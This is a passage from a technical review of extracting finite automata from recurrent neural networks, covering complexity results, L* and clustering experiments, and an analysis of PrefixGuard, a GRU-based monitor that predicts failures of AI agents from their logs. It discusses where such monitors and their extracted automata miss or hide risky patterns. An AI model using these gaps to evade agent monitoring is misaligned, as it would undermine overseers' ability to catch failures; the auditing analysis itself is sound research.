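The two languages also differ in how accurate an automaton is when it keeps only the last $j$ symbols, with $j$ smaller than $k$. If the answer depends on the $k$-th symbol from the end, the automaton no longer has that symbol, so it is right exactly half the time on random strings of at least $k$ symbols, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For $k = 20$, keeping 19 symbols takes more than half a million states and is no more accurate than keeping none.

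If the question is whether there is a 1 among the last $k$ symbols, an automaton that looks only at the last $j$ is wrong when the latest 1 is between $j + 1$ and $k$ symbols back. On random strings this has probability

$$2^{-j} - 2^{-k}$$

With $k = 20$ and $j = 10$, the automaton has 11 states and is wrong on about 0.1% of strings. If a 1 marks a failed step and only 1% of steps fail, the error rate is 8.6%. All the errors occur because the automaton keeps track of a failure for only 10 steps, while the monitor keeps track of it for 20.

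Both examples suggest that recording how long ago something last happened takes few states, while keeping an exact record of many separate events takes many. Suppose an AI agent has ten tools, and a monitor alerts whenever the agent uses a tool that has failed before. An exact automaton needs at least 1,024 states, one for each possible set of failed tools. Two different sets can't share a state, because using a tool that is in only one of them must cause an alert in one case but not the other. With 20 tools, the minimum is over a million states.

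### Checking an automaton against a network

Two DFAs can be compared in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved several negative results and one positive one about comparing a network with an automaton, in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied networks trained as language models, which weight each string by the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols and of its end.

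The theorems mainly compare these networks with probabilistic automata, which attach probabilities to transitions and to stopping. Some of the theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0 and leave positive values unchanged. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

| Question | Networks | Strings | Result |
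|---|---|---|---|
| Do the network and a probabilistic automaton give equal weights? | ReLU, one hidden layer | all | undecidable |
| Does a DFA accept any string to which the network gives at least a certain weight? | ReLU, one hidden layer | all | undecidable |
| Do the network and a probabilistic automaton give equal weights? | ReLU, one hidden layer | up to length $m$ | EXP-hard |
| Do any weights differ by more than $c$? | any computable activation, weights sum to 1 | all | decidable |
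| Do any weights differ by more than $c$? | the same, including LSTMs and GRUs | up to length $N$ | NP-hard |

The proof of the first result uses Siegelmann and Sontag's construction and strings of a single letter. The automaton has one state, in which it adds another letter or stops, each with probability 1/2. The network simulates a Turing machine as it reads and gives the same probabilities until the machine halts, when its probabilities become unequal. The two models are therefore equivalent if and only if the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because the distance would be zero exactly when the two were equivalent.

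This theorem doesn't cover classifiers, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves a corresponding result for them. No algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network used as a classifier accepts any string. The network accepts none exactly when it is equivalent to a one-state DFA that rejects everything, so equivalence between such classifiers and DFAs is also undecidable. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether their equivalence problem remains undecidable for sigmoid and tanh, the activation functions that GRUs and LSTMs normally use.

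None of the undecidability results applies to a network with fixed precision, because it has finitely many hidden states and a program could in principle go through all of them. The obstacle for deployed networks is therefore the amount of computation. For the network with 16 units, the bound on the length of the shortest disagreement also becomes usable in theory, but it requires testing strings of up to about $10^{154}$ symbols.

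The EXP-hardness result means that no polynomial-time algorithm can check agreement up to length $m$ in every case. The result depends on writing $m$ in binary. One million takes only 20 binary digits, so even a program whose running time is proportional to $m$ takes time exponential in the size of its input. The theorem is not an obstacle if an agent's runs have at most a few dozen steps, but the number of possible runs is still an obstacle.

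The positive result applies to networks whose weights over strings form a probability distribution. An algorithm can compare the two models string by string until the strings checked account for at least $1 - c$ of the total probability in each model. No remaining string can have a weight above $c$ in either model, so no later difference can exceed $c$. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. A small maximum difference is also a weak guarantee, because two models that each spread their probability evenly over a million strings, with no string in common, never differ by more than one in a million on any string.

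The NP-hardness result seems the most relevant to practice because it holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with only two bits per number. NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. But the network in the proof has no memory and gives all strings of the same length the same weight. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which is nondeterministic and encodes a hard logic problem in its many parallel paths. The proof therefore doesn't show that comparing a network with a deterministic automaton is hard.

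### Finding the smallest automaton that fits the data

An auditor may have only recorded strings and the network's answers to them. Many automata will fit these data, and the smallest is the easiest to read. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard. This differs from minimising a given automaton, which is easy. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) explains that the learner is free to choose the answers for all strings outside the sample, and that a good choice can make the automaton much smaller.

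Graph colouring shows why this choice is hard. The task is to colour a set of points with as few colours as possible so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, review a construction by Chenyi Zhang that turns any graph into a sample of labelled strings. Each point becomes a one-symbol prefix, and each line becomes a continuation that separates the prefixes for its two ends. Joined points therefore need different states. Points that are not joined can share a state, because no label in the sample separates them. The graph can be coloured with $K$ colours if and only if an automaton with $K + 1$ states fits the sample, and graph colouring is NP-hard.

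Gold's proof concerned Mealy machines, which attach their outputs to transitions instead of states and can be slightly smaller than DFAs. A Mealy machine needs one state to recognise binary strings that end in 0, but a DFA needs two. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, found that this difference invalidated two published adaptations of the proof to DFAs with two symbols. They gave counterexamples to both adaptations and supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds.

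Settling for an automaton that is only approximately the smallest doesn't remove the difficulty. Let $\text{opt}$ be the number of states in the smallest DFA that fits the sample. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result with fewer than

$$\text{opt}^{\,c}$$

states, for any constant $c$. This holds even for two symbols, and even if the algorithm may return a nondeterministic automaton or a regular expression. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened the result to nearly the worst one possible. In terms of the sample size $n$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest, for any positive $\varepsilon$. The unmerged prefix tree already comes within a factor proportional to $n$.

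These theorems concern worst-case samples, and some samples are much easier. If the sample contains every string up to a given length, an algorithm by Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the strings is missing. An auditor who can run the network can use it to label the missing strings, but the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The state-merging algorithm RPNI also finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time if the sample contains enough strings to rule out every wrong merge.

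A monitor gives an answer after every step, so a sample of recorded runs includes every prefix of each run. Dumitru and colleagues proved that finding the smallest automaton is still NP-hard for such samples, even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of one binary string, which corresponds to a single run with an alert or no alert at each step. For several runs, they also ruled out approximation within any polynomial factor, unless P = NP. Whether a good approximation is possible for a single run remains open. They consider algorithms for well-behaved samples the more promising direction.

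Gold's result and its successors matter most to an auditor who has logs but can't run the network. An auditor who can run it can use L*, which avoids this difficulty by choosing its own strings. But L* needs correct answers to its equivalence queries, so the auditor still has to check an automaton against the network. Even with correct answers, L* can't produce an exact automaton smaller than the minimal one, which has more than a million states for the language that depends on the 20th symbol from the end.

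## Why do networks trained on the same task yield automata of different sizes?

Two networks trained on the same strings may accept different languages, so their exact automata can differ in size. Either one may also differ from the minimal automaton for the intended language, which the task determines. Extraction methods add to the variation because some keep more of a network's peculiarities than others.

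Extracted automata varied widely in size in the original L* experiments by Weiss and colleagues, who trained networks on random languages with five symbols and minimal automata of five states. All the networks classified their training strings perfectly and scored at least 99.9% on held-out strings. L* returned automata with 150, 93 and 5 states from three GRUs with a hidden size of 50, each trained on a different language. The two larger automata were the last that L* proposed before a 30-second time limit. With a hidden size of 500, all three automata had five states.

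### A comparison across 3,600 networks

Dave and colleagues studied the variation on a larger scale, training networks on the seven Tomita grammars and on four Dyck languages, which consist of balanced strings with two, three, six or eight kinds of brackets. They used four types of network: LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MI-RNNs, which approximate second-order networks with fewer weights. They trained each type in five sizes, and each size from ten random starting points, or seeds. They also partly trained a second set of networks on the Tomita grammars, stopping once validation accuracy passed 85%. None of these networks exceeded 90%.

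They then applied L* and two clustering methods to every network. For clustering, they extracted five automata of increasing size, minimised them and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the validation set. They measured stability as the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten seeds.

On the Tomita grammars, L* and clustering produced automata of similar accuracy but very different sizes. The correct automaton for grammar 5 has four states. The largest automata L* produced for it had more than 200 states for LSTMs, GRUs and second-order networks, and about 150 for MI-RNNs. Clustering produced automata with fewer than ten states for most seeds. In their abstract, Dave and colleagues attribute L*'s counts of over 100 states on grammars 5 and 6 to partly trained networks, but in the detailed results they report the maxima for grammar 5 before they turn to partial training. The main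 set included networks that had failed to learn their task. On grammar 6, the standard deviation of the networks' own accuracy was 16 percentage points for LSTMs, 24 for GRUs, 26 for MI-RNNs and zero for second-order networks.

With the partly trained networks, L* produced no valid automaton from LSTMs or GRUs for grammars 3 and 7, and its results on grammars 5 and 6 varied widely between seeds. Clustering gave more consistent results, especially on second-order networks.

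Results on the Dyck languages were similar. GRUs were the most accurate networks, but clustering extracted the most accurate automata from second-order networks. For GRUs and MI-RNNs, the accuracy of automata extracted by L* often had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 points, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. For second-order networks, the standard deviation was 0.5 to 3 points with both methods. Some of the automata L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs were less accurate than guessing. Dave and colleagues also noticed that L*'s results depended heavily on the counterexamples supplied at the start.

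Dave and colleagues conclude that clustering is the more stable method. This is reasonable if the aim is to recover the grammar, but it doesn't show that clustering describes the networks better. L* never returns more states than an exact automaton needs, so a clustered automaton with fewer than ten states must disagree somewhere with a network for which L* returned 200. A partly trained network is right on at most 90% of test strings, so a perfectly correct automaton disagrees with it on at least 10%. Dave and colleagues did not measure fidelity, so their results don't show how closely L*'s large automata matched the networks either.

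Their measure of stability has a related weakness. If ten networks differ in accuracy, ten faithful automata will differ just as much, and the measure counts this as instability. A method that always returned the correct grammar, whatever the network had learned, would get a perfect score.

No finite automaton recognises the Dyck languages, so there is no correct state count to approach. Even an automaton that handles eight kinds of brackets only to a depth of two must remember which brackets are open, which takes 74 states (1 + 8 + 64, plus a sink). Clustering always returned fewer than 50 states.

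### What a mistake costs in states

Suppose a network computes parity correctly on every string except one of 20 symbols. To reproduce the mistake, an automaton must follow that string symbol by symbol, which takes 21 states, one for each prefix from the empty string to the complete string. None of these states can merge, because each prefix has exactly one continuation that leads to the mistake, and these continuations all have different lengths. The two ordinary parity states handle all other strings. The minimal automaton therefore has 23 states instead of 2, and in general a single mistake on a string of $\ell$ symbols raises the count to $\ell + 3$.

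If a network makes ten mistakes on randomly chosen strings of 20 symbols, the automaton that matches it exactly has roughly 150 states instead of two. The two-state automaton still agrees with the network on all but ten of the about one million strings of that length.

Mistakes that follow a simple rule take far fewer states to describe than irregular ones. If a network trained on grammar 5 accepts every string of even length, two states describe it exactly, which is fewer than the correct language needs. A large automaton is therefore a sign of irregular mistakes, though these may be very rare.

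A network with high test accuracy can still make many such mistakes. Weiss and colleagues cite an LSTM-based network that Kyle Gorman and Richard Sproat trained on 22 million examples of writing out numbers. It made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but made a few on a new set of 240,000.

### A summary or a corrected model?

A small automaton that leaves out the network's mistakes can be regarded as a corrected model. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) found that whether L* corrects mistakes or copies them depends on the mistakes. They generated random automata with 20 to 60 states and permanently flipped the answer to each string with a small probability. They then ran a variant of L* on the noisy version, using random strings in place of equivalence queries and a limit of 250 rounds. The table gives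 averages, and the state counts come from a separate batch of automata.

| Share of answers flipped | States returned | Disagreement with the original automaton | Disagreement with the noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 67 | 0.006% | 0.10% |
| 0.15% | 77 | 0.03% | 0.17% |
| 0.25% | 95 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| 0.5% | 142 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 183 | 12.6% | 13.3% |

With 0.1% of answers flipped, L* returned an automaton about sixteen times closer to the original than the noisy version was. This removed most of the noise, though the returned automaton had more states than the original. With 1% flipped, L* returned an automaton with 183 states that matched neither version well. The extra states recorded individual flipped answers without predicting others, so a large automaton can also be unfaithful.

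The stopping rule also affected the automaton's size. Ye and colleagues saved L*'s current automaton every ten rounds and, at the end, returned the smallest one that nearly agreed with the last. At the lowest noise level, this reduced the average size from 67 states to 45, and the smaller automata were about as close to the original as the larger ones.

The outcome was different when the errors followed a rule. In another experiment, the faulty version also accepted any string whose running total ended at zero or below. L* then usually produced an automaton closer to the faulty version than to the original, even when the two versions differed on fewer than 0.1% of strings.

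Ye and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. A network's mistakes come from a fixed update rule applied at every step, so they probably resemble the running total more than independent random errors. One example is the LSTM that miscounted a's and b's because its counter drifted. If most mistakes are like this, L* will tend to copy them when its counterexamples reveal them.

A corrected automaton, however, no longer summarizes the network. If a monitor's automaton has four states because the extraction discarded the monitor's errors, an auditor who reads it learns only how the monitor should behave.

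### The type of network and the grammar

Wang and colleagues compared network types while holding the extraction method fixed. They trained simple recurrent networks, second-order networks, MI-RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs, with roughly equal numbers of weights for each grammar, until all of them classified the training strings perfectly. For each type and grammar, they repeated the 130 k-means extraction attempts from their evaluation of second-order networks.

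Their measure of how evenly a grammar splits strings is called entropy. If $r$ is the share of strings of length $N$ that the grammar accepts, the entropy is the limit, for long strings, of

$$1 + \frac{\log_2\bigl(r(1-r)\bigr)}{N}$$

Grammars 1, 2 and 7 have an entropy of 0, because the number of strings they accept grows at most polynomially with length. Grammars 5 and 6 accept a fixed proportion of strings and have an entropy of 1. Grammars 3 and 4 are in between. For grammar 4, the number of accepted strings grows by a factor of about 1.84 with each symbol, which gives an entropy of 0.88.

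All types of network yielded some correct automata for the grammars with lower entropy. On grammars 5 and 6, only second-order networks and MI-RNNs did, though Wang and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that MI-RNNs also failed on grammar 5. They were surprised by the poor results for LSTMs and GRUs, which had learned the training strings faster than the other types. They tentatively suggest that hidden states with different meanings may lie close together in these networks and be distinguished by the gates, in which case k-means would cluster them together.

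This is a limitation of k-means with few clusters, since Weiss and colleagues used L* to recover the correct automata for all seven grammars from GRUs. The hidden states of a gated network may be hard to cluster even though its answers are perfectly regular. Ginn and colleagues avoided gated networks for a similar reason, which is that their memory cells retain information about the whole sequence of earlier hidden states.

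### Noise during training

Training can also make hidden states easier to separate. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, the networks are simple recurrent ones with 20 units and random noise in the update:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} \circ \xi_t + b)$$

$W_x$ and $W_h$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants, $\xi_t$ is a vector of random numbers and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function tanh is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. A unit with an input near zero therefore passes the noise on, while a unit with a large positive or negative input stays near 1 or −1 despite the noise. To answer reliably, the network has to push its active units towards 1 or −1. The training procedure also penalises large weights, which pushes unneeded units towards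 zero. The noise barely affects these inactive units because it is proportional to a unit's previous value.

In a network trained on grammar 3, only four units stayed active, and each was always close to 1 or −1. The network used eight of the 16 possible combinations, so its hidden states formed eight clusters. From any given cluster, the same symbol always led to the same next cluster, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández could extract an eight-state automaton without choosing a grid or a value of $k$. Minimisation reduced it to the correct five states.

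These clusters were also stable. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, but in tests on two languages they made no errors on strings of a million symbols. An ordinary LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on grammar 3, and much earlier on a language that required remembering the first symbol. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández moved a hidden state away from its cluster, the state returned to the centre of a valid cluster within a few steps.

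In the toy parity network, each 0 in the input roughly doubles the distance between 1 and a hidden state near it, so errors there grow. A saturated tanh unit shrinks errors at every step because its curve is nearly flat. Ginn and colleagues aimed for a similar effect by keeping the recurrent weights small, which limits how far apart one step can move two hidden states.

### How hidden states merge during training

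Hidden states can also come together without added noise, as they did in the parity network of van Rossem and Saxe. Suppose two prefixes require the same answers after every continuation, and the network already answers correctly after the first prefix. Because the readout is continuous, moving the second prefix's hidden state towards the first's also moves the network's answers after the second prefix towards the correct ones. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, which often pulls the two hidden states together.

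Van Rossem and Saxe turned this argument into a model of two nearby hidden states. In the model, the two merge completely only if all their required answers agree and

$$C < N \cdot G^{\,n-m}$$

$N$ is the number of continuations in the training data that follow both prefixes, $m$ is the length of the shorter prefix and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. $G$ is the factor by which one step multiplies the distance between hidden states at the start of training, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. If $G$ is 0.5, each additional symbol in the shorter prefix doubles the right-hand side.

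Merging can therefore fail because there is too little training data or because the initial weights are too large. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both and found a sharp boundary, although all the networks learned their training strings. On one side, the networks kept a separate hidden state for every training string and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. On the other side, enough hidden states merged to form a finite automaton, and accuracy on the long strings was 100%. For parity, one network with perfect training accuracy could thus have about two thousand separate hidden states, while another reduces to a machine with two states.

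Some hidden states also fail to merge in the successful networks. The condition for merging is harder to meet for short prefixes, and some pairs of hidden states never come close enough to attract each other. The automaton for parity therefore had many more than two states before minimisation. Van Rossem and Saxe counted hidden states as identical if they were within a small distance of each other, so the count before minimisation also depends on that tolerance.

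The model considers only two hidden states at a time and ignores random variation in the training steps, so it doesn't explain every aspect of training. But the same pattern appeared with tanh units and on random languages whose automata had up to seven states. Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, though the patterns of attention between symbols did merge.

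### Reading a state count on its own

A four-state automaton could come from a network that has learned a four-state language perfectly. It could also come from a faulty network if clustering discarded the faults, or if L* stopped before it found a counterexample. The network may also have learned a different four-state language, as happened with the LSTM that was only 83% accurate on grammar 5.

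A count of 200 states from L* is more informative than the same count from a clustering method before minimisation, which may consist mostly of redundant states. The L* count is a lower limit on the size of any exact automaton for that network. However, it doesn't show whether the task is complicated or the network makes irregular mistakes, and the automaton may still match the network poorly.

A reader needs to know the extraction method, its stopping rule and whether it minimised the result to interpret either number. They also need the automaton's fidelity to the network, measured on strings as long as those the network will process in use. If the count rises sharply after a developer retrains a monitor, the auditor has reason to look for new mistakes, even if test accuracy hasn't changed. A stable count is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because an extraction method that discards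 the network's mistakes will discard new ones too.

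## How well do automata reproduce monitors of AI agents?

Researchers know which automaton a network well trained on a Tomita grammar should yield, but nobody knows the right automaton for a monitor of AI agents, which takes a log of clicks, tool calls and error messages and outputs a risk score. Huang and colleagues at the University of Liverpool built such a monitor, PrefixGuard, and extracted automata from it. In the first version of their paper, published in May 2026, the largest automaton had 187 states, and on three of the four benchmarks the automata kept less than half of the network's AUPRC. In the heavily revised September version, the automata averaged between 5.0 and 32.3 states and kept 90.9% of the network's AUPRC.

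WebArena tests agents on tasks in a web browser, $\tau^2$-Bench on customer-service conversations with tool use, SkillsBench on coding tasks and TerminalBench on command-line tasks.

### From log entries to events

Agents record their steps in many formats, so PrefixGuard first rewrites each step as a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model proposes the parser for each benchmark from training examples. Ordinary code then does the conversion, and the monitor needs no language model while it runs. In the May version, the language model worked from 12 sample steps per benchmark, and a person spent less than half an hour checking that the parser filled the required fields.

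Each record then becomes a long vector of word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in the record but rare elsewhere. A small neural network, the projection, turns this vector into one score $\ell_{t,k}$ for each event type $k$. From these scores, PrefixGuard computes two versions of the event:

$$a_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t / T_g), \qquad z_t = \arg\max_k \ell_{t,k}$$

The GRU reads the soft event $a_t$, a list of event-type probabilities that add up to 1. The temperature $T_g$ controls how evenly they are spread. The automaton reads only the hard event $z_t$, which is the most likely type. If the projection gives a step a probability of 0.55 for event 3 and 0.45 for event 7, the GRU receives both numbers, but the automaton receives only event 3, as it would if event 3's probability were 0.99.

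Training adjusts the projection and the GRU together, so the projection learns to group steps into event types that help predict failure, rather than types defined in advance. It may assign the same type to two quite different actions. An additional term in the training objective rewards confident assignments for single steps and variety across many steps, which discourages the projection from putting every step into one type.

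The training targets depend on the warning horizon $H$. A prefix of a run is positive if the run fails within $H$ further steps. For a failed run of 20 steps and $H = 3$, the prefixes of 17, 18, 19 and 20 steps are positive. The 20-step prefix is the complete run, so a warning at that point comes too late to help.

In September, Huang and colleagues tested the resulting network, a GRU, at six horizons on each of four benchmarks. It had a higher average AUPRC than every competing method in all 24 settings. Averaged over horizons, its lead over the strongest competitor, an LSTM that reads only tool names and statuses, was 12.0 to 21.9 percentage points. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

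The GRU is also small, with 16 hidden units on three benchmarks and 32 on TerminalBench in the May version. Its input events come from a short list, which makes an automaton at least plausible.

### What the automaton learns from

Huang and colleagues fit the automaton to prefixes labelled with the recorded outcomes. After training, they freeze the projection, convert every training run into a sequence of hard events and attach the targets the GRU was trained on. The automaton and the GRU therefore share an alphabet and labels. The induction algorithm does not use the GRU's hidden states or risk scores, so any agreement between the two models arises because both approximate the same outcomes.

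PrefixGuard's automaton is less closely tied to the network than automata extracted by querying a network. L* adds states when it finds a string on which the network and the automaton differ, so it can reproduce the network's mistakes. PrefixGuard's automaton has no such mechanism. Suppose that 200 training runs begin with the same sequence of events and 20 of them fail within the horizon. The automaton will assign this history a risk near 10%. If the GRU scores it at 60%, an auditor who reads the automaton will not see that the GRU overestimates the risk.

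The automaton may also make the opposite error and miss a pattern that the GRU has learned correctly, either because the pattern depends on the soft probabilities or because the algorithm merged the histories that reveal it. Huang and colleagues state on their project page that the automaton is meant to make the learned events open to inspection, not to be the strongest scorer. This is a reasonable aim, but inspecting the events is not the same as inspecting the GRU, which raises the alerts.

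### The May version

The first version used RPNI, the state-merging algorithm which undoes any merge that combines an accepting node with a rejecting one. Huang and colleagues removed event sequences that occurred with both labels, ran RPNI on the rest and estimated a risk for each state from separate calibration runs. The results in the next table are for $H = 3$ and are averages over several training runs. The last column is the ratio of the two AUPRCs after subtracting the chance level (the share of positive prefixes) from each.

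| Benchmark | Positive prefixes | GRU AUPRC | Automaton AUPRC | Retention | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 36.3% | 0.900 | 0.792 | 88% | 80% |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 8.9% | 0.696 | 0.316 | 45% | 37% |
| SkillsBench | 9.2% | 0.533 | 0.190 | 36% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | 7.0% | 0.557 | 0.184 | 33% | 23% |

WebArena runs are short, averaging about nine steps, so a window of a few steps covers a large part of each failed run. This makes the chance level high and inflates the WebArena automaton's score, but even after correcting for chance, it scores far higher than the others.

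The GRU recognised the last moments before a failure more easily than a longer run-up, but the automaton did not. On validation runs from $\tau^2$-Bench, shortening the horizon from three steps to one raised the GRU's AUPRC from 0.687 to 0.862 but lowered the automaton's from 0.270 to 0.194. The pattern was the same on SkillsBench.

Huang and colleagues also audited one automaton per benchmark in detail. They call a state trusted if at least ten calibration prefixes end in it.

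| Benchmark | States | Trusted states | Prefixes in the five busiest states | Highest risk of any state | AUPRC of this automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 29 | 27 | 55% | 0.857 | 0.649 |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 20 | 13 | 92% | 0.372 | 0.248 |
| SkillsBench | 151 | 74 | 60% | 0.589 | 0.169 |
| TerminalBench | 187 | 166 | 62% | 0.269 | 0.145 |

The AUPRCs here are lower than in the first table because these are different automata, so these state counts don't apply to the first table's AUPRCs. On WebArena, the automaton with 29 states reached an AUPRC of 0.649, compared with 0.792 in the first table. Huang and colleagues extracted it from a trainable finite-state model, a monitor designed differently from the GRU. The automata behind the averages in the first table had about 32, 16, 117 and 184 states.

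A small automaton was not necessarily a useful description. The automaton for $\tau^2$-Bench had the fewest states of the four, but about 60% of all test prefixes fell in a single state, which mostly covers greetings and identity checks. An auditor could read the whole table quickly and still learn little about what distinguishes most of the runs. On SkillsBench, half of the states had risk values based on fewer than ten calibration prefixes. Runs rarely visit these states, since the other half covered 98.5% of test prefixes, but they still take up half of the printed table.

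The most discouraging comparison was on TerminalBench. On validation runs, the automaton with 187 states had an AUPRC of 0.138, while a predictor that used only the identities of the agent and language model, and none of the agent's steps, reached 0.170. When Huang and colleagues built a separate automaton for each of the 45 combinations of agent and model, the AUPRC rose to 0.248, but the automata had 709 states in total. The same approach hardly helped on SkillsBench.

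The automata's risk values were accurate on average even where their ranking was poor. On SkillsBench, the average gap between predicted risk and the observed share of failures was under 1 percentage point for the automata and 7.5 for the GRU. On TerminalBench, it was 0.1 points for the automata and 3.3 for the GRU. The automata do better here because each state's risk is a frequency counted on held-out runs, so it should be close to the observed rate on similar data. But a model that gives every prefix the overall average would also have a small gap, even though it doesn't separate safe runs from dangerous ones.

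### Merging prefixes with similar risk

RPNI suits strings whose labels follow a fixed rule. Agent outcomes are noisier, because the same events can precede success in one run and failure in another. A single pair of opposite labels at corresponding positions in two branches stops RPNI from merging them, even if hundreds of other runs suggest that the branches are equivalent. Removing the sequences that occur with both labels does not solve this, because a merge can also put different sequences with opposite labels in the same state.

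For the September version, Huang and colleagues replaced RPNI with a method adapted from ALERGIA, an algorithm from 1994 that merges nodes if the same symbols follow them about equally often. Their adaptation compares how often failure follows. It works as follows:

1. Build a prefix tree from the hard events. At each node, count the training prefixes that end there, $n$, and the positive ones among them, $m$. The node's observed risk is $\hat r = m/n$.
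2. Make the root the first state of the automaton.
3. Among the nodes directly below the existing states, take the one with the most prefixes and compare it with every existing state.
4. If it is compatible with any of them, fold it into the one whose risk is closest. This means redirecting the incoming edge, adding the counts together and merging the branches below. If it is compatible with none, make it a new state.
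5. Repeat the last two steps until no nodes are left, then send every missing transition to a sink.

Two nodes $u$ and $v$ pass the compatibility test if

$$|\hat r_u - \hat r_v| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\eta}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right)$$

and the nodes that follow them on each shared event also pass, all the way down the tree. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a frequency observed in $n$ independent trials is likely to be from the true probability. With the default $\eta = 0.05$, the square root is about 1.36, and the true risk of a node lies within $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ of the observed one with at least 95% probability. The test therefore asks whether the ranges for the two nodes overlap.

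Two nodes with 100 prefixes each can differ by up to 27 percentage points and still merge. With 10,000 prefixes each, the limit is 2.7 points. The merge test is therefore stricter where there is more data, and a single odd run can no longer block a merge between two common histories.

The disadvantage is that two histories with different risks can pass the test when there are too few runs to show the difference. For example, a state might have 10,000 prefixes and a risk of 10%. The test needs 13 prefixes to separate a rarer history from this state if the history's observed risk is 50%, and about 250 if it is 20%. With fewer prefixes, the algorithm can merge a history that is twice as dangerous into the state, unless later events reveal the difference. This matters more than the average AUPRC to an auditor looking for unusual failures.

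The inequality also assumes independent observations. Each run contributes at most one prefix to any node of the original tree, so the assumption is fairly reasonable there, except when runs are repeated attempts at the same task. After a merge creates a loop, one run may contribute several prefixes to the same state. The count then exceeds the number of independent observations, and the 95% figure no longer holds exactly.

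The training counts determine only which nodes merge. The finished automaton's risk values come from the calibration runs, with some smoothing. If a run produces an event for which the current state has no transition in the training data, the run enters the sink and stays there. The sink has a single risk value, so the automaton gives the same score at every later step, whatever the agent does.

### The September results

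The new automata kept an average of 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC across all 24 settings. Some of these settings have long or unlimited horizons, where a high share of positives can inflate retention. Both versions have test results only at $H = 3$, where retention was lower on two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Retention, May | Retention, September |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 88% | 93% |
| $\tau^2$-Bench | 45% | 91% |
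| SkillsBench | 36% | 86% |
| TerminalBench | 33% | 72% |

The September column averages about 86%, which is still a large improvement. The two benchmarks that had produced the largest automata also produced ones with far fewer states.

The columns don't isolate the effect of the merging rule, because the data also changed. The test set for $\tau^2$-Bench, for example, shrank from 1,824 runs in May to 1,083 in September. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared RPNI, risk merging and an unmerged prefix tree on the same frozen events in the September version, so the resulting automata differ only in which histories share a state. The unmerged tree is the largest of the three by construction, and it has no state for a history that did not occur in training.

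The two merging rules can produce automata of very different sizes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built automata directly from the recorded actions of agents, without a neural network. On retail tasks from $\tau^2$-Bench, RPNI still had 14,249 states when it reached a two-minute time limit, while ALERGIA produced 25 states from the same runs. On airline tasks, the counts were 6,506 and 23. RPNI had not finished, so its counts might have fallen further, and ALERGIA compared the frequencies of actions, not of failures. Even so, the gap is so large that the change of rule is the most likely reason PrefixGuard's automata shrank. It is less certain how much of the gain in AUPRC the change explains.

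Cho and colleagues propose a simpler method than either. They merge all prefixes that end in the same action, which gives one state per action plus a start state. Their twelve datasets had between 6 and 42 different actions, so their automata had between 7 and 43 states. Because these counts depend only on the number of actions, they are not evidence that the agents' behaviour is simple.

They do give a useful comparison for PrefixGuard. An automaton that records only the latest event needs 17 states for 16 event types and 33 for 32. The September automata, at 5.0 to 32.3 states on average, are mostly no larger than this. An automaton with five states can't record which of 16 events came last, so it can only sort histories into a few broad levels of risk.

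### Why a few states can be enough

A monitor that depends little on the order of events can tolerate a lot of merging. In the May version of their paper, Huang and colleagues tested how much order mattered by shuffling the steps within each prefix and keeping the label. The GRU's AUPRC fell only from 0.908 to 0.901 on WebArena and from 0.687 to 0.681 on $\tau^2$-Bench, so the content of the steps carried nearly all the information on those two benchmarks. Order mattered more on SkillsBench, where AUPRC fell from 0.526 to 0.269, and on TerminalBench, where it fell from 0.548 to 0.375.

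In September, the automata retained the most on WebArena and $\tau^2$-Bench, the two benchmarks where shuffling did the least harm. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and the poor result for $\tau^2$-Bench in May shows that a bad merging method can lose information even when order hardly matters. But the pattern makes sense, because merging two prefixes that contain the same steps in a different order loses no information about risk if both carry the same risk.

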